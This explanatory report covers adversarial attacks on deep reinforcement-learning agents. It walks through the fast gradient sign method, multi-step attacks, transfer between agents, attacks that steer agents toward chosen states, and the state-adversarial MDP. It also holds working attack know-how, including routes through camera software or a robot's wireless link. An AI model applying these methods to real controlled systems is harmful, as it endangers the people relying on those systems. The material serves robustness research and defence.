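# Adversarial attacks on reinforcement-learning agents: why so many use a single gradient step, and how agents are defended

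## How a reinforcement-learning agent works and where an attacker can interfere

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. The trained program is called an agent. In most current work, a neural network maps the agent's observations to its actions. Researchers have trained such agents to play video games, control robots, drive cars and manage energy use.

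A change to an image that is too slight for a person to notice can make a neural network classify the image wrongly. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* that reinforcement-learning agents that use neural networks share this weakness. They altered the screen images that reached trained game-playing agents, and the agents' scores fell sharply. Because the agent keeps acting while the attacker computes, many such attacks save time by computing only a single gradient of the network, as the fast gradient sign method does.

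### The loop of observation, action and reward

In the Atari version of Pong, a simple table-tennis video game, a reinforcement-learning agent controls the right-hand paddle and the computer controls the left. The agent gains a point when it gets the ball past the computer's paddle and loses a point when it misses the ball. The Farama Foundation's documentation page for the game, *Pong*, lists six actions: do nothing, fire, right, left, and each direction combined with fire. At every step the agent receives an observation, picks one of these actions, and receives a reward equal to the change in score, which is usually zero. This loop repeats until one side has 21 points.

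The Atari console produces 60 colour images a second, each 210 by 160 pixels. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to play from these images alone. They first converted each frame to greyscale, shrank it, and cropped it to 84 by 84 pixels. They did this to reduce computation, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains. Each observation stacks four of these frames, because a single frame shows where the ball is but not where it is heading. The network's input is therefore 4 × 84 × 84 = 28,224 numbers, which most implementations rescale to lie between 0 and 1.

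Mnih and colleagues had the agent choose an action on every fourth frame and repeat it on the frames in between. This gives fifteen decisions a second at normal game speed, so the decision interval, meaning the time between successive choices, is about 67 milliseconds. For Space Invaders, they had the agent choose on every third frame, because a four-frame interval happened to hide the blinking lasers.

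The network is small. In the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the network coded for an Atari agent has three convolutional layers, which pick out local patterns in the image, and two fully connected layers. With six actions, it has about 1.7 million weights. The size matters to an attacker because it affects how long it takes to compute a gradient.

### What the agent learns

A policy is the function that turns an observation into an action, or into a probability for each action. In symbols, $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ when it observes $s$. Training looks for a policy with a high return, the total reward over an episode (here, one game). During training most algorithms shrink later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that the return from step $t$ to the final step $T$ is

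$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a point won a hundred decisions from now is worth about 0.37 of a point won immediately. Papers usually report the undiscounted total, which in Pong ranges from −21 to 21. The agent of Mnih and colleagues averaged 20, compared with −3 for an expert human player and −20.4 for random play.

The value $V^\pi(s)$ of a situation is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows policy $\pi$. Mnih and colleagues plotted their network's estimate over a short stretch of Seaquest, a submarine game. The estimate jumped when an enemy appeared, peaked as the agent's torpedo was about to hit it, and dropped back once the enemy was gone. The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ now and follows $\pi$ afterwards. When the Pong ball is about to reach the agent's paddle, one movement may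 have a much higher Q-value than the other. The Q-values should be close together when the ball has just left for the far side, because there is still time to correct a wrong move.

Two algorithms recur in the literature on attacks. DQN (deep Q-network), the method of Mnih and colleagues, learns to estimate the Q-value of every available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which learns the policy directly and limits how far each update can usefully move it. PPO also learns a value function, which it uses to judge whether an action turned out better than expected.

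DQN works only when the agent chooses from a fixed list of actions, while PPO also works when an action is a set of continuous quantities, such as the forces at a robot's joints. For simulated robots, Schulman and colleagues used a policy network with two hidden layers of 64 units each, far smaller than the Atari network.

A DQN agent takes the action with the highest estimated Q-value, however small its lead. In a made-up example, "left" has a Q-value of 0.52 and "right" has one of 0.50. An attacker can reverse the choice by shifting the gap between them by slightly more than 0.02, even though the network's estimates hardly change.

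### Four places to interfere

*Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Pan and colleagues, 2019) sorts attacks by the part of the loop that the attacker alters: the observation, the action, or the dynamics of the environment (the rules by which one situation leads to the next). Training is a fourth point of entry. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five targets because it counts the reward and the policy separately.

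- **Observation.** The attacker changes some pixels on their way to the agent. The ball in the game is where it was, but the network's input differs.
- **Action.** The agent chooses "left" and the game receives "right". In a robot, the equivalent is a tampered control signal between the controller and a motor.
- **Dynamics.** The ball speeds up, or bounces at an angle that never occurred in training. Xiao and colleagues give the physical examples of a changed road surface under a self-driving car and a changed distribution of mass in a robot.
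- **Training.** The attacker corrupts the rewards or the experience from which the agent learns, and the finished policy is bad from the start.

Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, instead group tampering with actions under dynamics, since both change what happens in the environment whatever the agent has decided. An altered observation leaves the true situation unchanged, and it does harm only if it changes the agent's decision. Altering the ball's image on the agent's screen does not move the ball, so the attacker has to make the agent send the paddle to the wrong place at a moment when that loses a point.

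In games with several players, an attacker can also confuse the agent without altering any of these directly, by training an opponent that behaves in legal but odd ways.

This report covers only attacks that alter the agent's observations after training. Most of the early work studied these attacks, partly because methods already existed for image classifiers and partly because the experiments are easy to run. The researcher modifies a list of numbers before it enters the network and doesn't need to change the simulator.

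### How large a change, and with what knowledge

An attacker free to repaint the whole screen could make any agent lose, so studies cap the change. The cap is the perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$. In its usual form it applies to each input number separately. If $\eta$ is the perturbation that the attacker adds to the observation, then

$$\|\eta\|_\infty = \max_i |\eta_i| \le \epsilon.$$

With pixel values between 0 and 1, a budget of 0.01 lets each pixel change by up to 1% of the full range, or about two and a half of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary image. Huang and colleagues found that a budget of 0.001, about a quarter of one grey level, was in many cases enough to cut an agent's score by half or more. Saving the altered image in a standard 8-bit format would round away a change this small. An 8-bit video feed cannot carry it either, so the attacker has to alter the rescaled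 numbers just before they enter the network. The result is therefore strong evidence that the networks are fragile, but weaker evidence that they can be attacked through a camera.

Other budgets limit the total change and let the attacker distribute it unevenly. Huang and colleagues tested one that allows a total change of $\epsilon$ times the number of inputs. For a Pong observation and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the total is about 28, enough to turn 28 pixel values from black to white if the rest stay unchanged. In one of their Pong examples, the best attack within such a budget added a false ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real one. At equal $\epsilon$, this budget allowed the most damaging attacks, although a false ball is easier to spot than a faint change across the whole screen.

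The damage a perturbation does depends on its pattern as well as its size. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports attacks on nine agents, covering three Atari games and three training algorithms. Random noise caused no significant drop in return, but computed perturbations with a budget of 0.01 ruined the performance of eight of the nine. An attacker needs information about the agent to find an effective pattern.

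In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's architecture and weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see the weights but may be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), defines the terms more strictly for machine learning in general. Under its definitions, a white-box attacker has full knowledge, including of the training data, a black-box attacker has little or none, and grey-box covers anything in between.

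Papers on agents do not always follow this usage. Huang and colleagues tested two "black-box" attackers. The better informed one knew the training environment, the algorithm and the architecture, and lacked only the random starting weights, so NIST would call it grey-box. The other did not know the training algorithm either. Both used a separate agent trained on the same game, computed perturbations against it, and applied them to the victim. The attacks were weaker when the attacker knew less, but in most games even the less informed attacker lowered scores significantly.

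Knowing the network's weights also saves an attacker time, because the gradient then takes only one forward and one backward pass to compute. An attacker who can only submit queries may have to estimate the gradient by nudging each input number up and then down and recording how the output changes. That takes two queries per number, or 56,448 for a single Pong observation. Xiao and colleagues class the basic form of this attack as too slow for real time.

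Attacks also differ in aim. In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants the agent to make a mistake of any kind, and researchers usually judge the attack by how far the agent's return falls. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to make the agent take a particular action, such as moving the paddle down now, or to steer it into a particular later situation.

### A route to the observation, and what it presupposes

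Xiao and colleagues suggest that an attacker might reach the images through malicious software in the program that processes pictures from the camera, or by interfering with the wireless link between a robot and the computer that controls it. To attack through the link, the attacker must be able to read and rewrite its traffic, computing a change to each frame and passing the altered frame on before the controller needs it. A white-box attack also requires a copy of the controller's network.

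The standard single-step attack may also require write access to the agent's memory. It computes a change for all four stacked frames together, and Tekgul and colleagues point out that the earlier three, which are already in memory by then, can be altered only with such access. They consider this too strong an assumption, because an attacker who could write to the memory could overwrite it outright and would not need subtle perturbations. The attacker in their own study can read the agent's memory but cannot write to it, reset the game or return to an earlier state.

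The same objection applies, with less force, to the data link, since whoever controls it could swap in entirely different frames. Tekgul and colleagues answer that a defender would easily detect a crude swap, whereas a small perturbation may escape both human observers and automatic checks. That seems right if someone is checking, but otherwise the attacker has little reason to be subtle. The attacks on deployed systems that NIST describes targeted face recognition, phishing detection and malware detection, not reinforcement learning, and some were much cruder than anything in the research literature. People trying to get past one commercial phishing detector cropped, masked or blurred their images without using any optimisation. NIST gives a different reason for studying white-box attacks, which is to test a system against the worst case.

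A simulator can be paused while the attacker computes, but on a live system, such as a moving robot, the attacker must finish before the agent's next decision. In Pong at normal speed, that gives it at most a fifteenth of a second. Does that really leave time for only one gradient step?

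## The single-step attack and how it is computed

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses a single gradient step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) devised it for image classifiers in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They wanted to train classifiers on altered images, but the existing way of making them required a separate constrained optimisation for each image, which took too much computation to repeat throughout training.

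### The best change within the budget

The attacker first chooses a loss $J(s)$, a number that rises as the network's output for observation $s$ gets worse. The gradient $g = \nabla_s J(s)$ lists how fast the loss changes as each input number increases. A forward pass through the network computes the output, and a backward pass then computes the whole gradient, which has 28,224 entries for a Pong observation.

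For a small perturbation $\eta$, the loss is close to its linear approximation:

$$J(s+\eta) \approx J(s) + \sum_i g_i\,\eta_i.$$

The attacker wants the largest possible sum while keeping every $|\eta_i| \le \epsilon$. Because this cap applies to each input separately, the attacker can maximise each term on its own. Where $g_i$ is positive, the best choice is $\eta_i = +\epsilon$, and where it is negative, $\eta_i = -\epsilon$. Either way the term contributes $\epsilon|g_i|$. The best perturbation and the resulting rise in the loss are therefore

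$$\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad \sum_i g_i\,\eta_i = \epsilon \sum_i |g_i| = \epsilon\, m\, n,$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the mean absolute value of the gradient's entries. Every input with a nonzero gradient moves by the full budget, however little it matters to the network.

The factor $n$ makes tiny changes dangerous. Suppose a DQN agent prefers "left" to "right" by 0.2 in Q-value, and this gap is a linear function of the observation with a mean absolute gradient of 0.01 (both numbers are invented). With a budget of 0.001, the attacker can shift the gap by 0.001 × 0.01 × 28,224, or about 0.28. The agent now prefers "right" by about 0.08, although no pixel has changed by more than about a quarter of a grey level.

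Random noise of the same size causes a much smaller shift. If the attacker picks the sign of each change by coin toss, the contributions mostly cancel, and their expected sum is zero. When all the gradient's entries have the same size, the typical shift grows with $\sqrt{n}$ instead of $n$. In the example it is about 0.0017, 168 times smaller than the FGSM shift. This probably explains why Tekgul and colleagues found that random noise barely affected their Atari agents.

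Huang and colleagues also worked out the best perturbation for two other kinds of budget, each scaled so that changing every input by $\epsilon$ would use it up exactly.

- **L2 norm.** The attacker limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation to $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$. The best choice points straight along the gradient: $\eta = \epsilon\sqrt{n}\; g / \|g\|_2$. Inputs with large gradients change more than the rest.
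- **L1 norm.** The attacker limits the sum of all changes to $\epsilon n$. The best choice is to rank the inputs by $|g_i|$ and push the top ones to the end of their range, black or white, until the budget runs out.

If pixels had no maximum or minimum, the rises in the linearised loss would obey

$$\epsilon\,\|g\|_1 \;\le\; \epsilon\sqrt{n}\,\|g\|_2 \;\le\; \epsilon\, n\,\|g\|_\infty,$$

with the per-pixel budget on the left, the L2 budget in the middle and the L1 budget on the right. This fits the finding that the L1 budget allowed the most damaging attacks at equal $\epsilon$. The argument is only a rough guide, because pixels do have limits and because a linear approximation is least reliable when a pixel goes all the way from black to white.

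### How far to trust the linear approximation

For logistic regression, a classifier that depends only on a weighted sum of the inputs, FGSM is exact, meaning that no other perturbation within the per-pixel budget does more damage. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on normal images and 99% on images altered by FGSM with a budget of 0.25.

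Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks are nearly linear because designers build them from nearly linear units, which are easy to train. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this directly. Many networks divide the space of possible inputs into regions and are exactly linear within each one. The paper found that an FGSM perturbation crosses many of these regions, typically more than a step in a random direction does, and concluded that the linear explanation rests on a false assumption.

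By contrast, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that the network's score for the wrong class rose almost linearly along the straight line from an image to its altered version, with a correlation above 0.9. The two findings are compatible, since a path made of many short straight pieces can still be nearly straight overall. FGSM works as long as the loss keeps rising over most of the step, even if the network is not strictly linear.

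The approximation also improves as the budget shrinks. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports that for small budgets FGSM often finds almost the same perturbations as a many-step attack. Its budget for handwritten digits was 0.3 of the pixel range, whereas the attacks on Atari agents described above used 0.001 to 0.01. A single step may therefore come closer to matching a many-step attack on these agents than it does on digit classifiers, although the networks differ too much for a strict comparison.

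### A loss for an agent

For a classifier, the loss measures disagreement with the true label. An agent has no such label. As Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features across MDPs*, points out, there is no ground truth for the right action in a given state, so an attack that changes the action may not even hurt the agent. Huang and colleagues put the agent's own preferred action, $a^*$, in place of the label:

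$$J(s) = -\log \pi(a^* \mid s).$$

Raising this loss lowers the probability of $a^*$. The attacker holds $a^*$ fixed while computing the gradient and assumes that $a^*$ is a good action.

When the agent plays badly, pushing it away from its first choice can help it. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) present *RoAd-RL*, a software library and benchmark for such attacks. They tested a PPO agent that had not learned to land a simulated spacecraft well. Its return, averaged over budgets from 0 to 0.05, was about 28% higher under FGSM than without an attack. They warn against reading this as robustness.

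DQN needs one more adjustment. A DQN agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, so as a probability distribution its policy gives 1 to that action and 0 to the others. A slight change to the observation usually leaves these numbers exactly as they were, and the gradient is zero. Huang and colleagues therefore passed the Q-values through a softmax, which turns them into smoothly varying probabilities:

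$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}}.$$

Q-values of 0.52 and 0.50 become probabilities of 50.5% and 49.5%. Only the attacker uses the softmax. The agent still picks the highest Q-value.

Differentiating the loss shows what the attacker is pushing on:

$$\nabla_s J = \sum_{a \ne a^*} \pi(a \mid s)\; \nabla_s \big[\,Q(s,a) - Q(s,a^*)\,\big].$$

Each term raises one alternative relative to the preferred action, and likelier alternatives get more weight. With only two actions there is a single gap, and the probability multiplying it does not affect the gradient's signs, so FGSM produces exactly the perturbation in the worked example.

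The softmax can make FGSM fail when its inputs are far apart. Carlini and Wagner studied classifiers trained by defensive distillation, a defence that made the networks' final scores roughly a hundred times larger. The softmax outputs were then so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient usually vanished in 32-bit arithmetic, and FGSM failed. The same would happen to a DQN agent whose best Q-value was 200 above the next, since $e^{-200}$ is too small for a 32-bit number to represent. The agent would still not be safe, because an attacker could take the gradient of the gap between the Q-values directly.

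Agents with continuous actions have no list from which to read off a preferred action. Some training methods produce a second network, the critic, which estimates the Q-value of any action. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an FGSM variant that carries the gradient from the critic back through the policy network to the observation. In simplified form, the attacker moves the observation against

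$$\nabla_\eta\, Q\big(s,\ \pi(s+\eta)\big),$$

evaluated at $\eta = 0$. Here $\pi(s+\eta)$ is the action that the agent takes when it sees the altered observation, while the true situation stays the same.

PPO does not supply such a critic, because its value function rates states, not actions. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gets around this by having the attacker train a critic before the attack, using recordings of the agent. A penalty during training keeps the critic's estimate from jumping when the action changes slightly.

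### Pushing towards the worst action

Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, object that making the best action less likely need not make a terrible one more likely. They aim at $a_w$, the action with the lowest Q-value, and lower the loss

$$J_w(s) = -\log \pi(a_w \mid s).$$

Suppose an agent has three actions with Q-values of 1.0, 0.9 and −5. Under the loss of Huang and colleagues, the third action has a softmax weight of only about 0.1%, so the attack pushes the agent almost entirely towards the second. If it succeeds, the agent probably loses 0.1. Forcing the third action would make the agent lose 6, but the attacker would have to overturn a gap of 6 instead of 0.1, which in a linear model takes a shift 60 times as large. With a small budget, an attack aimed at the worst action may not change the agent's choice at all.

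Pattanaik and colleagues deal with this by trying several step lengths. They compute one gradient, scale it to length 1, and draw the step lengths at random. For each, they run the network on the altered observation to see which action the agent would take, and look up that action's Q-value in the true situation. They keep the altered observation that leads to the action with the lowest Q-value. This requires one backward pass, plus extra forward passes for each step length.

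On two simple control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill, their attack lowered the return more than Huang and colleagues' attack did. But the two attacks differ in both the loss and the checking of candidates. In the same experiments, even random perturbations beat Huang and colleagues' attack when the attacker tried several and kept the worst, so checking may account for much of the improvement.

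The tasks also favour random search, because the pole agent observes only four numbers and the car agent two. By the calculation above, following the signs of the gradient beats typical random noise by a factor of at most $\sqrt{n}$, which is 2 for the pole and 168 for Pong. The ranking of these attacks on small control tasks is therefore weak evidence of their ranking on images. The attack also uses the agent's Q-values to identify the worst action, so it needs an agent that has learned them well.

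### The Atari experiments and transfer between agents

Huang and colleagues trained agents on Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They used DQN and two algorithms that learn a policy directly, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C). For each game and algorithm, they trained five agents from different random weights and kept up to three that scored within 80% of the best. They averaged each result over ten games. All the agents had the same network architecture, so it cannot explain differences between the algorithms.

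They then attacked each agent with FGSM under all three norms and several budgets. A per-pixel budget of 0.001 often halved the score. Agents were vulnerable in every game and with all three algorithms, so the general finding is well supported. DQN agents were the most vulnerable, especially to per-pixel perturbations in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The ranking of the algorithms is less certain because some pairings of game and algorithm had only one agent good enough to test.

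For the black-box attacks, they paired each victim with every other agent they had kept for the same game and computed the gradient on that substitute. An attacker who knows less generally does less damage, but for most games and algorithms the L1 attacks did nearly as much damage when the substitute came from a different training algorithm as they did with full access to the victim. This may be because an L1 attack concentrates on the few most important pixels, which may be largely the same for different competent agents.

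*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) credits Behzadan and Munir with showing in 2017 that perturbations transfer between DQN agents with different architectures. Wu and colleagues cite another study that found strong transfer between agents trained with different algorithms.

An attacker who relies on transfer needs a substitute agent, but does not always have to train it in the victim's environment. Xiao and colleagues record the victim's observations and the Q-values it outputs, then train a copy to imitate those outputs. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) builds the substitute from existing recordings of safe behaviour, without querying the victim during this step or the search for perturbations. A single-step attack then needs one forward and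 one backward pass through the substitute.

### Attacks that take more steps

Schott and colleagues distinguish two ways of stating the attacker's problem. The attacker looks either for the most damaging perturbation within a fixed budget or for the smallest perturbation that changes the output. The best-known iterative attacks each address one of these problems.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) solves the fixed-budget problem by repeating small FGSM steps:

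$$s^{(k+1)} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(s^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_s J(s^{(k)})\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ brings any input that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original value back to that limit. The attacker recomputes the gradient at each new point, so the perturbation can follow the curve of the loss. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, and the steps must run in order. PGD often starts from a random point within the budget, and an attacker can repeat the search from several starting points and keep the best result.

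The result of PGD depends on its step size. If it takes $K$ steps of size $\epsilon/K$ from the original observation and the gradient's signs never change, it ends exactly where FGSM does. If some signs flip, those inputs move back and part of the budget goes unused. Mohan and colleagues use this step size by default, which may help explain why, in their benchmark, FGSM lowered the average return of a DQN agent on the landing task by 21% and PGD by only 15%. Mądry and colleagues used larger steps. On handwritten digits, they took 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3, so an input could move back for a few steps and still use the full budget.

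The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest perturbation that works. In its L2 form, the attacker minimises

$$\|\eta\|_2^2 + c\, f(s+\eta),$$

where $f$ stays positive until the network's output changes as the attacker intends. In the original, $f$ is the gap between the highest score among the other classes and the score of the target class. For a DQN agent, Q-values can take the place of the scores. The constant $c$ sets how much a successful change counts against a small one. A change of variables, $s+\eta = \tfrac12(\tanh w + 1)$, keeps every pixel between 0 and 1 whatever value $w$ takes.

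The attack takes a lot of computation because the right $c$ differs between inputs. Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of $c$ for each image, narrowing the range each time, and ran 10,000 optimisation steps for each value, for a total of 200,000 gradient computations. They note that 1,000 steps usually came within 5% of the best result, which would reduce the total to about 20,000. The attack could take up to a few minutes per image on their hardware.

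| Attack | Gradient computations per input |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 |
| Pattanaik and colleagues | 1, plus forward passes for each step length tried |
| PGD, default of Mohan and colleagues | 10 |
| PGD, Mądry and colleagues, small photographs | 7 in training, 20 in the hardest test |
| PGD, Mądry and colleagues, handwritten digits | 40 in training, 2,000 in the hardest test (100 steps from each of 20 starting points) |
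| Carlini–Wagner | about 20,000 to 200,000 |

Researchers who test defences use enough steps for the attack's search to converge. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used between 100 and 10,000 steps to reach convergence in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

Huang and colleagues knew of other methods when they chose FGSM. They explain that exploratory research commonly uses a method that needs little computation, even if it succeeds somewhat less often. This was reasonable for their purpose, because agents that fail under a weak attack are also vulnerable to stronger ones. They do not cite the time between an agent's decisions as a reason, and a slower attack would have been possible in their simulated games.

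## How attacking an agent differs from attacking an image classifier

The single-step attack came to reinforcement learning from image classification almost unchanged. The attacker still differentiates a network's output with respect to its input, and the formulas for the best perturbation under each norm stay the same because they depend only on the gradient and the budget. Attacks also still transfer between networks. Huang and colleagues had thought they might not, because two agents with different starting weights meet different situations during training and so could have learned to rely on quite different features.

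An image classifier labels one image at a time, while an agent makes a long series of linked decisions, and the attacker cares about their total effect.

### Lost return instead of a wrong label

An attack on a classifier succeeds when it makes the classifier choose the wrong label. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) point out in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that an attack on an agent succeeds only to the extent that it reduces the agent's reward.

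In Pong, changing an agent's action sometimes has no effect. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, checked the game's six actions and found only three distinct effects: the paddle moves up, moves down or stays put. If an attacker changes "right" to "right and fire", the attack success rate goes up, but the paddle moves as before. A high success rate is therefore weak evidence of harm unless the return also falls.

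### A chain of linked decisions

A classifier that mislabels one photograph can still label the next one correctly. But an agent's wrong action changes the situation it faces next, so a single mistake can leave it in a state it cannot recover from.

An attacker can use this to steer the agent. Lin and colleagues tried to bring Atari agents to a chosen target state, using what they call the enchanting attack. They trained a network to predict future frames and used it to test 2,000 action sequences. They kept the 400 that came closest to the target, sampled new sequences similar to those, and repeated the process. Then they computed a perturbation that would make the agent take the first action of the best sequence, and planned again from the state the agent reached. In three of five games, they reached targets fewer than 40 steps ahead more than 70% of the time. They did worse in Seaquest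 and Chopper Command, where random enemies made the predictions less accurate. The targets were states that a random series of actions had already reached from the same starting point, so the experiment shows that steering works but not that an attacker can bring an agent to any state it chooses.

Successive observations also resemble each other. From one Pong frame to the next, only the ball and paddles move, so a perturbation computed for one frame tends to work on the next few. Kos and Song computed a new FGSM perturbation on every tenth frame and reused it on the nine frames in between. This did as much damage as computing a new one for every frame.

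Some moments matter far more than others, as the Q-values in Pong suggest. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a perturbation makes the agent lose the point if it comes just as the ball arrives, but not if the ball is far away. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a narrow bridge, where losing nearly all the information in its observations makes crossing virtually impossible for an agent that could recover from the same loss in open terrain. An attacker can therefore leave most steps unperturbed and attack only at the moments that matter most.

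The attacker also has to repeat the attack many times. When Kos and Song attacked every tenth frame of Pong, they made about 125 injections per game, so a game lasted about 1,250 frames. Attacking every frame would take about 1,250 gradients with FGSM and 25 million with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses 20,000 gradients per input. On a live system, the attacker gets only one try at each step because it cannot rewind the episode.

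### A four-step example

In an invented example, a delivery robot makes four decisions. It first chooses between a road, a bridge and a detour, then keeps left or right at each of the other three. It receives a reward only at the end, which is 10 for arriving by road, 9 by the bridge, which has a toll, and 8 by the detour, which is slow.

Going left or right makes no difference on the road or the detour. On the bridge, it matters only at the third decision, where the railing on the right is missing. If the robot goes right there, it falls and the return is 0. The trained robot always takes the road, but it would keep left if it were on the bridge. The attacker's budget is large enough to force any action at any step.

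If the attacker flips the last three of the four decisions on the road, the robot still earns 10. On the bridge, flipping the second and fourth decisions doesn't lower the return, but flipping the third reduces it to zero.

| First action | Return if the attacker then stops | Return if the attacker continues as well as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Road | 10 | 10 |
| Bridge | 9 | 0 |
| Detour | 8 | 8 |

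The middle column contains the robot's Q-values. An attacker who wants to do the most damage at the current step forces the action with the lowest Q-value, which is the detour, at 8. After that no perturbation can do any harm, and the robot earns 8. An attacker who plans ahead forces the bridge, which looks less harmful because its Q-value is higher, and then forces the robot to the right at the third decision, so the robot earns 0.

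The first attacker goes wrong because a Q-value predicts what happens if nobody interferes afterwards, and this attacker intends to keep interfering. A cruder attack might do better by luck. The loss used by Huang and colleagues gives the bridge 73% of the weight and the detour 27%, so their attack may well send the robot onto the bridge.

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, call attackers that treat each step separately "myopic". They sort existing myopic methods into four types and prove that these methods can miss the strongest attack. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, attacked simulated walking robots. An earlier step-by-step attack made the robots stop, which left them with a small positive return. An attacker trained on whole episodes made them walk backwards, and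 the return became strongly negative.

### The state-adversarial Markov decision process

The standard model of an agent's task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function $R$, a discount factor $\gamma$ and the probabilities $p(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* adds an attacker to this model and names the result a state-adversarial MDP. For each state $s$ there is a set $B(s)$ of observations that the attacker may present in place of $s$, such as all images within the perturbation budget. The attacker is a function $\nu$ that picks one of them:

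$$\nu(s) \in B(s), \qquad a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s)), \qquad s' \sim p(\cdot \mid s, a).$$

The agent acts on the false observation $\nu(s)$, while the environment moves on from the true state $s$.

Under the model's assumptions, the perturbation depends only on the current state. This is true of FGSM but not of the perturbations that Kos and Song reuse, which depend on an earlier frame.

Now suppose the agent's policy is fixed, as it is after training. The paper proves that finding the best attacker is then an ordinary MDP in its own right, with the agent as part of the environment:

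- **State:** the true state $s$.
- **Action:** the false observation $\hat s$ that the attacker presents. A large penalty rules out anything outside $B(s)$.
- **Reward:** the agent's reward with the sign reversed.
- **Transitions:** $\hat p(s' \mid s,\hat s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s)\,p(s' \mid s,a)$, which combines the agent's response to $\hat s$ with the environment's response to the agent.

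The attacker's problem is therefore itself a reinforcement-learning problem, and standard theory applies. A best attacker exists, and it has no need to randomise. The agent's value under the best attack satisfies

$$V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big].$$

This equation produces the right-hand column of the delivery table because its $V(s')$ term already accounts for later attacks. A step-by-step attacker that minimises the Q-value in effect replaces that term with the agent's value without attacks.

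For a small problem, a computer can solve the equation by starting from any guess and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. This method is infeasible for Pong, where the agent chooses among six actions but the attacker's action is a whole observation of 28,224 numbers, so practical attackers have to approximate the solution.

### Whether an optimal robust policy exists

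An ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions always has a single policy that is best from every state, and it need not randomise. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* proves that neither property is guaranteed when an attacker controls the observations.

The proof uses a task with three states and two actions, "stay" and "move on", where moving on leads from state 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 back to 1. The agent earns 1 point whenever it leaves state 1 or stays in state 2 or 3. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an unattacked agent that always takes the rewarded action has a value of 100 from every state. But an attacker that can present any state as any other can make this agent stay in state 1 and move on from states 2 and 3, so that it earns nothing.

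An agent that ignores its observations is immune to attacks that alter them. The table shows this agent's value from each state for different probabilities of staying. The rows for 0%, 50% and 100% come from the paper, and the other two follow from the same equations.

| Probability of staying | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34 | 33 | 33 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 50 |
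| 90% | 61 | 66 | 63 |
| 99% | 43 | 85 | 71 |
| 100% | 0 | 100 | 100 |

No policy is best from every state under attack. To be so, it would have to earn 100 from states 2 and 3, as the policy in the last row does. This requires the agent to always stay, whatever state it observes. But then it never leaves state 1 and earns 0 from there, which is less than it would earn by tossing a coin.

The theorem applies only to policies without memory, and only when a policy must achieve the best value from every state simultaneously. If every episode starts in the same state, a designer needs only the best worst-case return from that state, and in a finite problem some policy achieves it.

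The result also depends on the attacker altering what the agent sees. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) proves that when the attacker alters the dynamics instead, a best robust policy exists and does not have to randomise. In that setting the agent still knows which state it is in, so it can choose the best action for each state separately.

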